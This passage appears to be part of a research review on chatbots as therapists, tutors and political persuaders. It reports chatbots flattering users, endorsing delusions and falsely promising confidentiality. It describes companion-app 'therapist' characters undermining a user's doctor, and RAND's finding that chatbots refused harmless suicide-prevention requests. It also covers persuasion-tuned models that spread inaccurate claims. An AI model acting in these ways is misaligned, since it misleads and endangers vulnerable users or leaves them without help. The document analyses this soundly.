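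With 43 to 60 people in each group, this trial could easily have missed a real advantage for the therapy app. Only 39% of the people assigned to ChatMind finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Still, the trial gives some reason to doubt that Therabot's clinical training explains its whole effect. A good part of that effect may come from writing about one's problems three times a week to a chatbot that gives kind replies.

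In the largest recent trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with psychologists or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved by about 2.2 points more than either of the other groups on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21. They also did better than the waiting list on depression, by 2 points, but no better than either group on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

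A companion paper on what appears to be the same trial makes this result look less impressive. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai and rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of the gap therefore came from the waiting list getting worse. The trial took place during a period of national stress, and Kai may have protected students from the worst of its effects, which would be a benefit. But anxiety rose as much among students in group therapy as among those on the waiting list, so Kai's better results than that therapy are weak evidence that a chatbot can match good human care.

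Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). Dolan adds that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That could mean they no longer needed it, or that some who did need it had accepted a lesser substitute.

Not every trial has found a benefit. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers tested the Wysa app with patients in London who were waiting for National Health Service therapy. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with the app (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). The researchers randomized only 76 people and lost contact with 30 of them, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

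### Why therapy needs an emotional bond

Psychologists call the relationship between a client and a therapist the therapeutic alliance. It combines an emotional bond with agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them. The alliance matters because much of therapy is unpleasant. A man with social anxiety may have to make a phone call he has avoided for years, and he is more likely to do it if he trusts the person who suggested it. He also has to admit what he is afraid of, which people rarely do with someone they expect to judge them.

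A Swedish trial offers some evidence on whether the alliance comes before or after improvement. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave people a nine-week online course. Participants in four of the six groups received weekly written feedback on their exercises, either from a human therapist or from an AI model whose drafts a psychologist checked. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who had written the feedback and misled the other half. Participants had consented in advance to possible deception.

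People who felt a stronger alliance during one part of the course tended to have milder symptoms in the next, even after the analysis accounted for their earlier symptoms. Milder symptoms did not predict a stronger alliance later, which counts against the idea that people simply come to like whoever is treating them once they feel better. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and some other difference between people, such as how hopeful they are, could produce the same pattern. Students in the trial of Kai who felt a stronger bond also improved more, but the strength of the bond was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the improvement.

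Whether a human or an AI wrote the feedback made no detectable difference to the therapeutic alliance or to participants' symptoms, and neither did which one participants believed had written it. The trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and could not establish that AI feedback was as good as human feedback within the margin the researchers had set. Even so, the alliance doesn't seem to depend much on believing that the feedback comes from a human.

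This makes emotional influence hard to remove from a therapy chatbot. A version that gave the same exercises in a flat, impersonal way might be safer in that fewer people would grow attached to it, but it might also help fewer people because fewer would do the exercises. To find out, researchers would have to keep the exercises the same and vary only the chatbot's manner, which none of these trials did.

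Therapy takes more than a bond. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the friendlier chatbots made people more attached but no healthier. Therapists use a client's trust to get the client to do or consider something uncomfortable. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten professional guidelines and therapy manuals from the United States and Britain. Nine stressed the alliance between therapist and client, and seven also called for redirecting clients, for instance by challenging their thinking. Language models have difficulty combining the two, since training them to be warm in the Oxford experiments also made them more likely to go along with a user's mistakes.

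Moore and colleagues also argue that a real alliance needs a human, because a chatbot has no identity and no stake in how the client fares. The trials' results address only part of this argument, because they measured how the relationship felt to the user. That feeling may do some good even if the chatbot has no stake in the outcome. But when something goes wrong, someone has to care enough to act, as the staff did in the Therabot trial.

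### General chatbots in the therapist's role

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles use a general-purpose product that no clinician supervises. Moore and colleagues tested how such models respond to serious symptoms. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten short messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a yes-or-no question for judging each reply. In one message, a client wondered why everyone was acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead", and an adequate reply had to say that the client was probably alive.

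Sixteen human therapists gave appropriate answers 93% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with instructions that summarized good clinical practice. They handled mania well, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. None of the models told the client in the example that they were alive. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy gave appropriate replies about half the time. One of them, Noni, expressed sympathy for the client's "difficult feelings after passing away".

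A yes-or-no test is crude because some therapists would reasonably ask a few questions before contradicting a delusion, and a single message doesn't allow for that. But the human therapists did much better than the chatbots on the same test.

In a second experiment, the team described fictional people with and without mental illness and asked the models questions from a long-running American survey, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Both models' answers were more stigmatizing toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression. The meaning of these answers is less clear, because a language model doesn't work or live alongside anyone. They would matter more if the same model also gave worse advice to a client with schizophrenia, which the experiment didn't test.

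Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes how the research organization RAND compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The three mostly agreed on questions that experts had rated very high or very low in risk, but varied on the rest. ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone who had been having suicidal thoughts. Gemini wouldn't say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Refusing to answer may protect a company from blame, but it can leave a frightened person or a worried friend without help.

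Companies have since replaced these models, so a newer test matters more. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected real chats from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding delusions. They gave other models up to 20 messages from one of these chats and asked for the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 16 kinds of behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings for the user.

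| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behavior | Relationship-related behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

These percentages don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use, because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had already behaved badly. That choice also makes the original chatbots look worse than models tested afresh. GPT-4o, for example, wrote most of the original replies but did much better when tested again. The comparison between models is more informative. OpenAI's models had clearly improved by GPT-5.4, which also discouraged users from harming themselves or others in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots. But newer or larger models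 weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-related behavior in 27.0% of its replies, about twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

The rate of failing to discourage self-harm was also higher in longer conversations, rising from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added another 350 messages from the same chat before the test. They couldn't reproduce the memory features and hidden instructions of real products, and these might make the problem worse or better. In earlier work, the automatic judge agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time. Still, the result fits the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which nearly all the failures came after the first reply.

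### "Therapist" characters on a companion app

Some companion apps let users talk to characters that claim to be therapists. Two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, investigated such characters on Character.AI. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) had long conversations with five of the most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters, each time playing a user who was taking an antidepressant and wanted to stop.

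At first the characters advised against stopping suddenly. Later in the conversations, two of them came to support reducing the dose with the chatbot supervising, and supplied a personal schedule. One of the two urged the user to follow its plan instead of the doctor's advice. Others flattered the user and belittled the doctor, with lines such as "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could".

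All five also told the user that the conversation was confidential, but Character.AI collects what users write and its terms allow it to share user data with third parties. These false assurances are a clear case of manipulation because they encourage people to trust the character and confide in it. The advice about medication is harder to classify, because a character that gives in to a persistent user may be sycophantic rather than manipulative, though the harm to the user could be the same.

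Five conversations can show that a problem occurs but not how often, and a determined tester can push a chatbot further than most patients would. The two groups also campaign for tighter regulation. But their main finding, that safeguards weakened as the conversation went on, matches what Moore and colleagues measured in real chats. Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters easily found such characters. Several American states have since begun to regulate AI therapy directly.

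### The feedback loop behind "AI psychosis"

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the delusions reported among some heavy chatbot users. Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The paper suggests that a chatbot can take the second person's role without needing to believe anything.

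Suppose a man named Daniel sees the same gray van outside his flat three mornings in a row and asks a chatbot whether someone is watching him. The chatbot was trained on human ratings that favored agreement, so it tells him that his instincts are worth listening to. Daniel becomes a little surer and writes back with more evidence, including a click on the phone line. His earlier messages stay in the conversation, so the next reply builds on a story in which surveillance is already likely. His sister tells him that the van belongs to a plumber. He finds the chatbot more understanding and calls her less, even though she is the person best placed to change his mind.

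There is some evidence for each step. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies made people more certain that they were in the right, and in Moore and colleagues' tests, longer chats brought out more delusion-related behavior. Some people may also be more susceptible. Dohnány and colleagues cite research showing that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often already isolated.

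Their own test of the whole loop involved no patients. They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia who hadn't been invited to a team lunch, while another copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, from suspicious to merely curious. In 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. If both are in points on the same ten-point scale, one extra point of paranoia from the user comes back through the chatbot as about 0.17 of a point:

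0.45 × 0.37 ≈ 0.17

An echo of that size would strengthen a belief that other factors were already sustaining, but it would soon fade without them. The simulation also can't show that people respond as GPT-4o-mini did, since a language model playing a paranoid user may be much more suggestible than a real paranoid user. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that many aspects of their proposal are speculative.

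AI psychosis is not a diagnosis, and reports of it can't establish the cause. Two contributors to the Oxford-led paper have seen similar patterns in British clinics among people with emerging psychosis and mania. But mania keeps people awake and talkative, and chatbots are available all night. Heavy chatbot use may therefore be a result of the illness, and the transcript would look much the same as if the chatbot had started it. The illness could also have begun independently and become worse because the chatbot kept agreeing with the person.

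Case reports also cannot show how common the problem is. They come from people who noticed the chatbot's role and told someone, and nobody knows how many similar users had no such trouble or recovered after a chatbot advised them to see a doctor. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to follow many users, or search a whole population's medical records, and compare heavy chatbot users with otherwise similar people. Dohnány and colleagues say the frequency is still unclear, both among vulnerable people and in general.

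### How a small percentage becomes a large number

OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 come closest to a count. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and the 0.15% with heightened attachment to ChatGPT, the company reported that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. At the time, about 800 million people used it each week. For psychosis or mania, the calculation is:

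800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for suicidal planning and 1.2 million for attachment, although some people probably belong to more than one group. Seven users in ten thousand is a small share, but it amounts to 560,000 people. The share is more useful for judging how typical the problem is, and the number of people for deciding how much help a company should be ready to provide.

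Neither figure measures harm caused by the chatbot. OpenAI counted people by what they wrote, so a suicidal user is counted whether they felt that way before they first used ChatGPT, got worse because of it, or called a crisis line because it persuaded them to.

Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose, for illustration, that the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania were 0.02%, or 160,000 people, and that OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. These false flags would add about 400,000 people, and the company would report 0.07%. The method could equally undercount, because someone who hides a delusion well may never write anything that a computer would flag.

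To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards and what would have happened to similar people without a chatbot. OpenAI has the conversations and hospitals have the outcomes, but neither usually has both.

### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Several families have filed lawsuits after a relative's suicide. According to Hengesbach and Winters, the families claim that chatbots encouraged isolation and in some cases supported suicidal thoughts and plans. The two best-known cases concern teenagers, and much of what the public has heard about both comes from the families' complaints, which give only one side.

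*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that its characters had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualized relationship, that one had posed as a therapist, and that the company had knowingly released a dangerous product to children. Character Technologies expressed sympathy, pointed to new safety features and argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Google said it had not designed or run the app.

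In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling was important for later cases, but it didn't establish what had happened, because a judge at that point has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. If they settle, no court will rule in this case on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Moore and colleagues write that he died "arguably at the suggestion" of a chatbot, but this is an interpretation of the messages, not a legal finding.

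*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the model to market and designed it to foster dependence.

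OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer of November 2025. It said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. No court had yet tested either account. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say harmful things in between.

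OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company therefore knew of a weakness that matters most for users who confide in ChatGPT for hours at a time, though this doesn't establish that a weakened safeguard caused Adam Raine's death.

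## Chatbot tutors and their students

A pupil who has misunderstood fractions often doesn't know it and depends on the tutor to point it out, whereas someone who looks for therapy usually knows that something is wrong. A tutor that is pleasant to talk to but slow to correct mistakes could therefore do harm that the pupil never notices.

Teachers who set up their own chatbots tend to make them encouraging. Of the 24 teachers who gave their chatbot a persona in the study *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), 18 asked for an encouraging one, 10 for a patient one and 5 for a professional one.

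A tutor's manner could affect how far pupils trust its answers, how hard they work and how much they rely on its help. Pupils may also pick up opinions from it. Researchers have tested reliance in real classrooms, but they varied the kind of help the tutor gave, not its personality. A few mostly small experiments have varied how friendly, agreeable or human a chatbot seemed and measured trust, motivation or learning. The evidence on opinions comes from large experiments with writing assistants rather than tutors.

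### Answers or hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. *PNAS* published the study in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both tutors.

The students had four 90-minute math sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

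- The control group had only the textbook and their notes.
- The "GPT Base" group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with instructions to help solve the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had a chatbot with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct answer and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

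These are average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the difference the researchers estimated.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the loss was 3.5 points. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but about the same in the exam.

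GPT Base seems to have harmed learning because students copied its answers. Many began by asking some version of "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions, so students probably hadn't learned its faulty methods. They were also no better at catching its arithmetic errors than its logical ones, although they knew arithmetic well. Students who copy answers without reading the explanations can rely heavily on a tutor without being persuaded by it.

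The experiment doesn't test how a chatbot's personality affects students, because the two chatbots gave different kinds of help. Their manner may also have differed, since GPT Tutor was instructed to be "encouraging" and to let students know they could solve the problem, while GPT Base was not. GPT Tutor did no measurable harm, but the most likely reason is that it withheld the answers.

### Tutors that improved results

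Other trials have found that AI tutoring can help. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's teaching model LearnLM drafted messages to pupils in British classrooms, and human tutors checked them. These pupils got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The tutors found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts, and no harmful content. One draft misquoted the pupil's own answer, and another included a word in the wrong language.

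The tutors more often had to correct LearnLM's manner, and 19.5% of their edits adjusted its persona or tone. The trial was exploratory, and it supports using an AI tutor under supervision more than letting one work alone.

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested an unsupervised chatbot tutor. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write a simple equation for the length of a fence and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants saw only the correct answer, read a general explanation or one that also covered their own mistake, or chatted with a tutor that asked guiding questions. The tutor led people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors.

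In a test immediately afterwards, the chat group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practice problems (p = .048). The researchers had predicted no benefit for learning. The chat group also found the session less frustrating, although it took them 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the others. They did no better on two questions that went beyond the practice problems, and part of their gain may come from the six extra minutes they spent practicing.

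### Why students misjudge what they have learned

Students in Turkey misjudged how much the chatbots had helped. After the exam, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group, although their scores were lower. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. GPT Base users were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the control group in exchange for AI help, and GPT Tutor users almost four more.

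The adults in the fence experiment made a similar mistake. Those who received any kind of explanation or tutoring felt better prepared than those who saw only the correct answer, and rated the feedback as more effective. As a group, however, they did not score significantly higher.

A company that chooses a tutor's personality from users' ratings could therefore make lessons more enjoyable without improving learning, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery. Tests taken without AI help are a better measure of learning. A tutor can also use students' work to decide what they need, instead of waiting for them to ask. Chung, whose team built an AI tutor for the programming language Python, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know". Chung's tutor chooses the next problem based on how students answer questions and revise their code, and on the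 quality of their chats.

### Friendly tutors and human tutors

*When Warmth Hurts Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2026), a poster at a psychology convention, describes the experiment that comes closest to testing a tutor's personality. Wang and Deng varied an AI tutor's sociability and its agency, meaning qualities such as initiative and assertiveness. The sociable tutor helped people remember the material, and the tutor with more agency helped them apply it to new problems. But a tutor with both features made people worse at applying what they had learned.

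If this result holds up, the chatbot manner that works best for a vocabulary drill may be wrong for a physics problem. The result needs replication, because the poster's abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, and testing combinations of features often produces chance findings.

A chatbot's warmth doesn't necessarily increase users' trust in it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how much it tailored its answers to the user's context, in an experiment with about 400 people. Neither emotional trust (p = .89) nor trust in the chatbot's competence (p = .35) differed significantly between the four versions. Tailoring did make the neutral chatbot seem warmer, so a tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes may seem kind even if nobody designed it to be. However, the participants weren't being tutored, and a pupil may have less reason to question a friendly teacher.

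In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) varied only whether students thought their tutor was human. Each of 27 computer science students had two text-based lessons on explaining Python code. The researchers told the students that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both lessons.

The students' typical ratings for enjoyment, connection and support for their independence were higher for the supposed human. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. With 27 students, the experiment could probably detect only a fairly large effect.

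In interviews, some students said that praise from the "AI" felt artificial. Some worked harder when they thought a human was on the other end, while others became anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions. A humanlike manner could therefore help some students and discourage others, and an average would hide this difference.

A chatbot's praise may influence students even if they discount it as coming from a machine. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery still influenced people who believed that AI had written the advice. Vu and colleagues review earlier studies of feedback with conflicting findings on trust. One found that students considered a supposed AI more trustworthy than a human, especially in its expertise, and another found the opposite.

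### Agreeable tutors and false beliefs

Agreeableness is a more obvious danger in a tutor than friendliness, because much of a tutor's job is correcting mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices solve problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The highly sycophantic chatbot left more of their misconceptions uncorrected. The sample is small, but this is one of the few experiments to measure how sycophancy affects learners' understanding and not just the model's answers.

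An agreeable tutor can strengthen a false belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose a pupil thinks there is a 50% chance that multiplying always makes a number bigger and a 50% chance that it does so only half the time. The tutor follows the pupil's lead and offers 3 × 4, 5 × 2, 6 × 7 and 10 × 3 as examples.

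If multiplying always makes numbers bigger, all four examples are certain to fit. If it does so half the time, four random examples would all fit with a probability of 1/16. The pupil's new confidence is:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/16) ≈ 0.94

The mathematics is sound, but the tutor picked the examples to suit the belief rather than at random, so they are no evidence for it. The example 6 × ½ would have refuted it. The paper concludes from its analysis that people who reason this way become more certain without getting closer to the truth, and it tests the idea in an online experiment in which people try to discover a hidden rule.

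Weaker pupils probably have the most to lose. *Check My Work?* (2025) argues that AI can help pupils who already know a subject move faster, but may confirm other pupils' misconceptions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) adds that students may defer to an AI's feedback without realizing that it depends on what they said earlier. A pupil may then mistake the chatbot's agreement for a fully independent opinion.

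Learners are also bad at catching a tutor's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning online from a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, the chatbot taught introductory statistics, and the team had planted the errors in advance. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access.

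A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), points out that most public chatbots sound confident by default, even when they are making things up. That may make errors harder to notice. But the 2025 study didn't compare a confident tutor with a hesitant one, so it can't show how much the tone contributed.

### A pupil who defends a wrong answer

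*Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, describes agreeable tutors as lacking "corrective friction", the ability to expose and correct a misconception. In a hypothetical example, Leo, an 11-year-old pupil, calculates that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. When the tutor asks him to check this, he insists that you add the tops and then the bottoms, and that his friend got the same answer.

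An agreeable tutor might reply, "That's a really logical method, and it's great that you and your friend worked it out! Let's go with 2/5." Leo is pleased and moves on, but the tutor has endorsed a rule that will give him wrong answers whenever he uses it.

A candid but kind tutor might reply, "I can see why you'd add the tops and bottoms, and lots of people try that. It doesn't work here, though. Which is more pizza, 2/5 or a half?" Leo can see that 2/5 is less than a half, although he started with a half and added to it. If he still insists on 2/5, the tutor shouldn't give way, but it could ask him to draw a pizza cut into six slices. A half is three slices and a third is two, which makes five slices, or 5/6.

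Both replies are friendly, but only one lets the wrong answer stand. A cold tutor that wrote "Wrong, it's 5/6" would be accurate, but Leo could copy the answer and learn as little as the students who copied from GPT Base.

In a real conversation published by Asher and colleagues, a participant wrote the wrong equation for a fence with a gate, and the tutor called it "a great start" before asking about a fence without a gate. After a second wrong equation, it said the participant was "definitely on the right track". The tutor didn't say outright that either equation was wrong, but it kept asking questions until the participant found the right one. This worked because the participant kept going. A pupil who closed the chat after the first reply might have thought the answer was nearly right.

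### Opinions picked up while writing

A chatbot can also influence students when it helps them write essays. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

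A larger study with newer methods found the same. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and standardized testing, and participants' views moved about half a point toward the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale's range, but a survey right after writing can't show how long the change lasts.

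People's views shifted even when they ignored the suggestions, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that people who write with AI put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into evaluating and developing the AI's. A student who rejects a suggested sentence about the unfairness of exams has still spent that moment thinking about unfairness, and may not consider the opposing argument.

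Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. If a company deliberately built in such a slant and hid it, this would be manipulation, because the student couldn't examine how the arguments were chosen. An unintended slant could have the same effect on the student.

Warnings about bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift. Yet Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings can work in medical decisions. Stressing how often the AI was wrong, instead of how often it was right, made people less likely to follow its bad recommendations or pick up its biases. This may be because a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, so a warning gives people an error to look for, while a one-sided suggestion for an essay may contain none. Schools would probably do better to have students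 write down their position before they turn on the assistant, but these experiments didn't test that.

### From adults to pupils

Pupils could be easier to influence than the adults in most of these experiments. Their opinions may be less settled, and they are still learning to judge sources. They may also use the same tutor for a whole school year, while the experiments on warmth, agreement and writing lasted a session or two.

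However, a tutor can't influence a student who ignores it. Asher and colleagues summarize a two-year randomized trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools. The median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Many messages were only one or two words long. Test scores rose by a modest 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The adults in the fence experiment were paid to finish, and their tutor started a chat after every attempt. The results of that experiment may therefore overstate both the benefits and the risks of a chatbot that students have to message first.

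The closest evidence on teenagers, from Turkey and Britain, concerns how a tutor helps, not its personality. To test the effect of personality, researchers could have a warm tutor and a neutral one give pupils the same hints for a full term. They would then need to measure whether pupils catch planted errors and how they do in an exam without AI some weeks later.

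## Political conversations with chatbots

No test can settle whether a voter is right about an issue such as rent control, so researchers who study political persuasion measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions and check separately whether the chatbot's claims were accurate. In the largest of these experiments, chatbots moved opinions most when they supplied many factual claims. Listening to people first, or tailoring the argument to them, helped much less.

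### An experiment with 19 models and 42,357 people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement about public policy from 0 to 100 and explained their view. The chatbot then tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen in advance, and the person rated the statement again. The 707 statements were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as health care, immigration and housing. People could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

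In the study, 42,357 people had about 91,000 conversations with a persuasive chatbot. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives the number of participants as nearly 77,000, but this counts people once for each of the study's three experiments they joined.

On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

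### Model size, training and instructions

The researchers varied several features of the chatbots to find out which ones made them more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
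| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are probably about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model would need more than a hundred times as much computing power to gain that much from size alone.

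The newer GPT-4o made far more factual claims than the older version when instructed to argue with information, which may be enough to explain why it was more persuasive. Its personality could also have contributed, since companies set a chatbot's manner during post-training, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed in enough detail to tell.

In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective training method used a second model to score possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade its reader. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards on the big commercial chatbots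 won't stop a propagandist who is willing to do the training.

### Many facts, some of them wrong

Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions. The plain instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described techniques such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or listening at length before arguing. Chatbots instructed to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and listening first were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

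Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

The link is fairly convincing because the team assigned the instructions at random. However, the correlation of 0.77 has a wide interval, from 0.09 to 0.99. A chatbot that argues with facts also sounds more expert and may write differently in other ways, so some of the effect could come from those differences rather than the claims themselves.

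An automated fact-checker, whose scores closely matched those of two professionals, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. The most persuasive versions did worse. When instructed to use information, the March version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, training and instructions:

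| | Average version | Most persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average version and nearly seven in the most persuasive ones.

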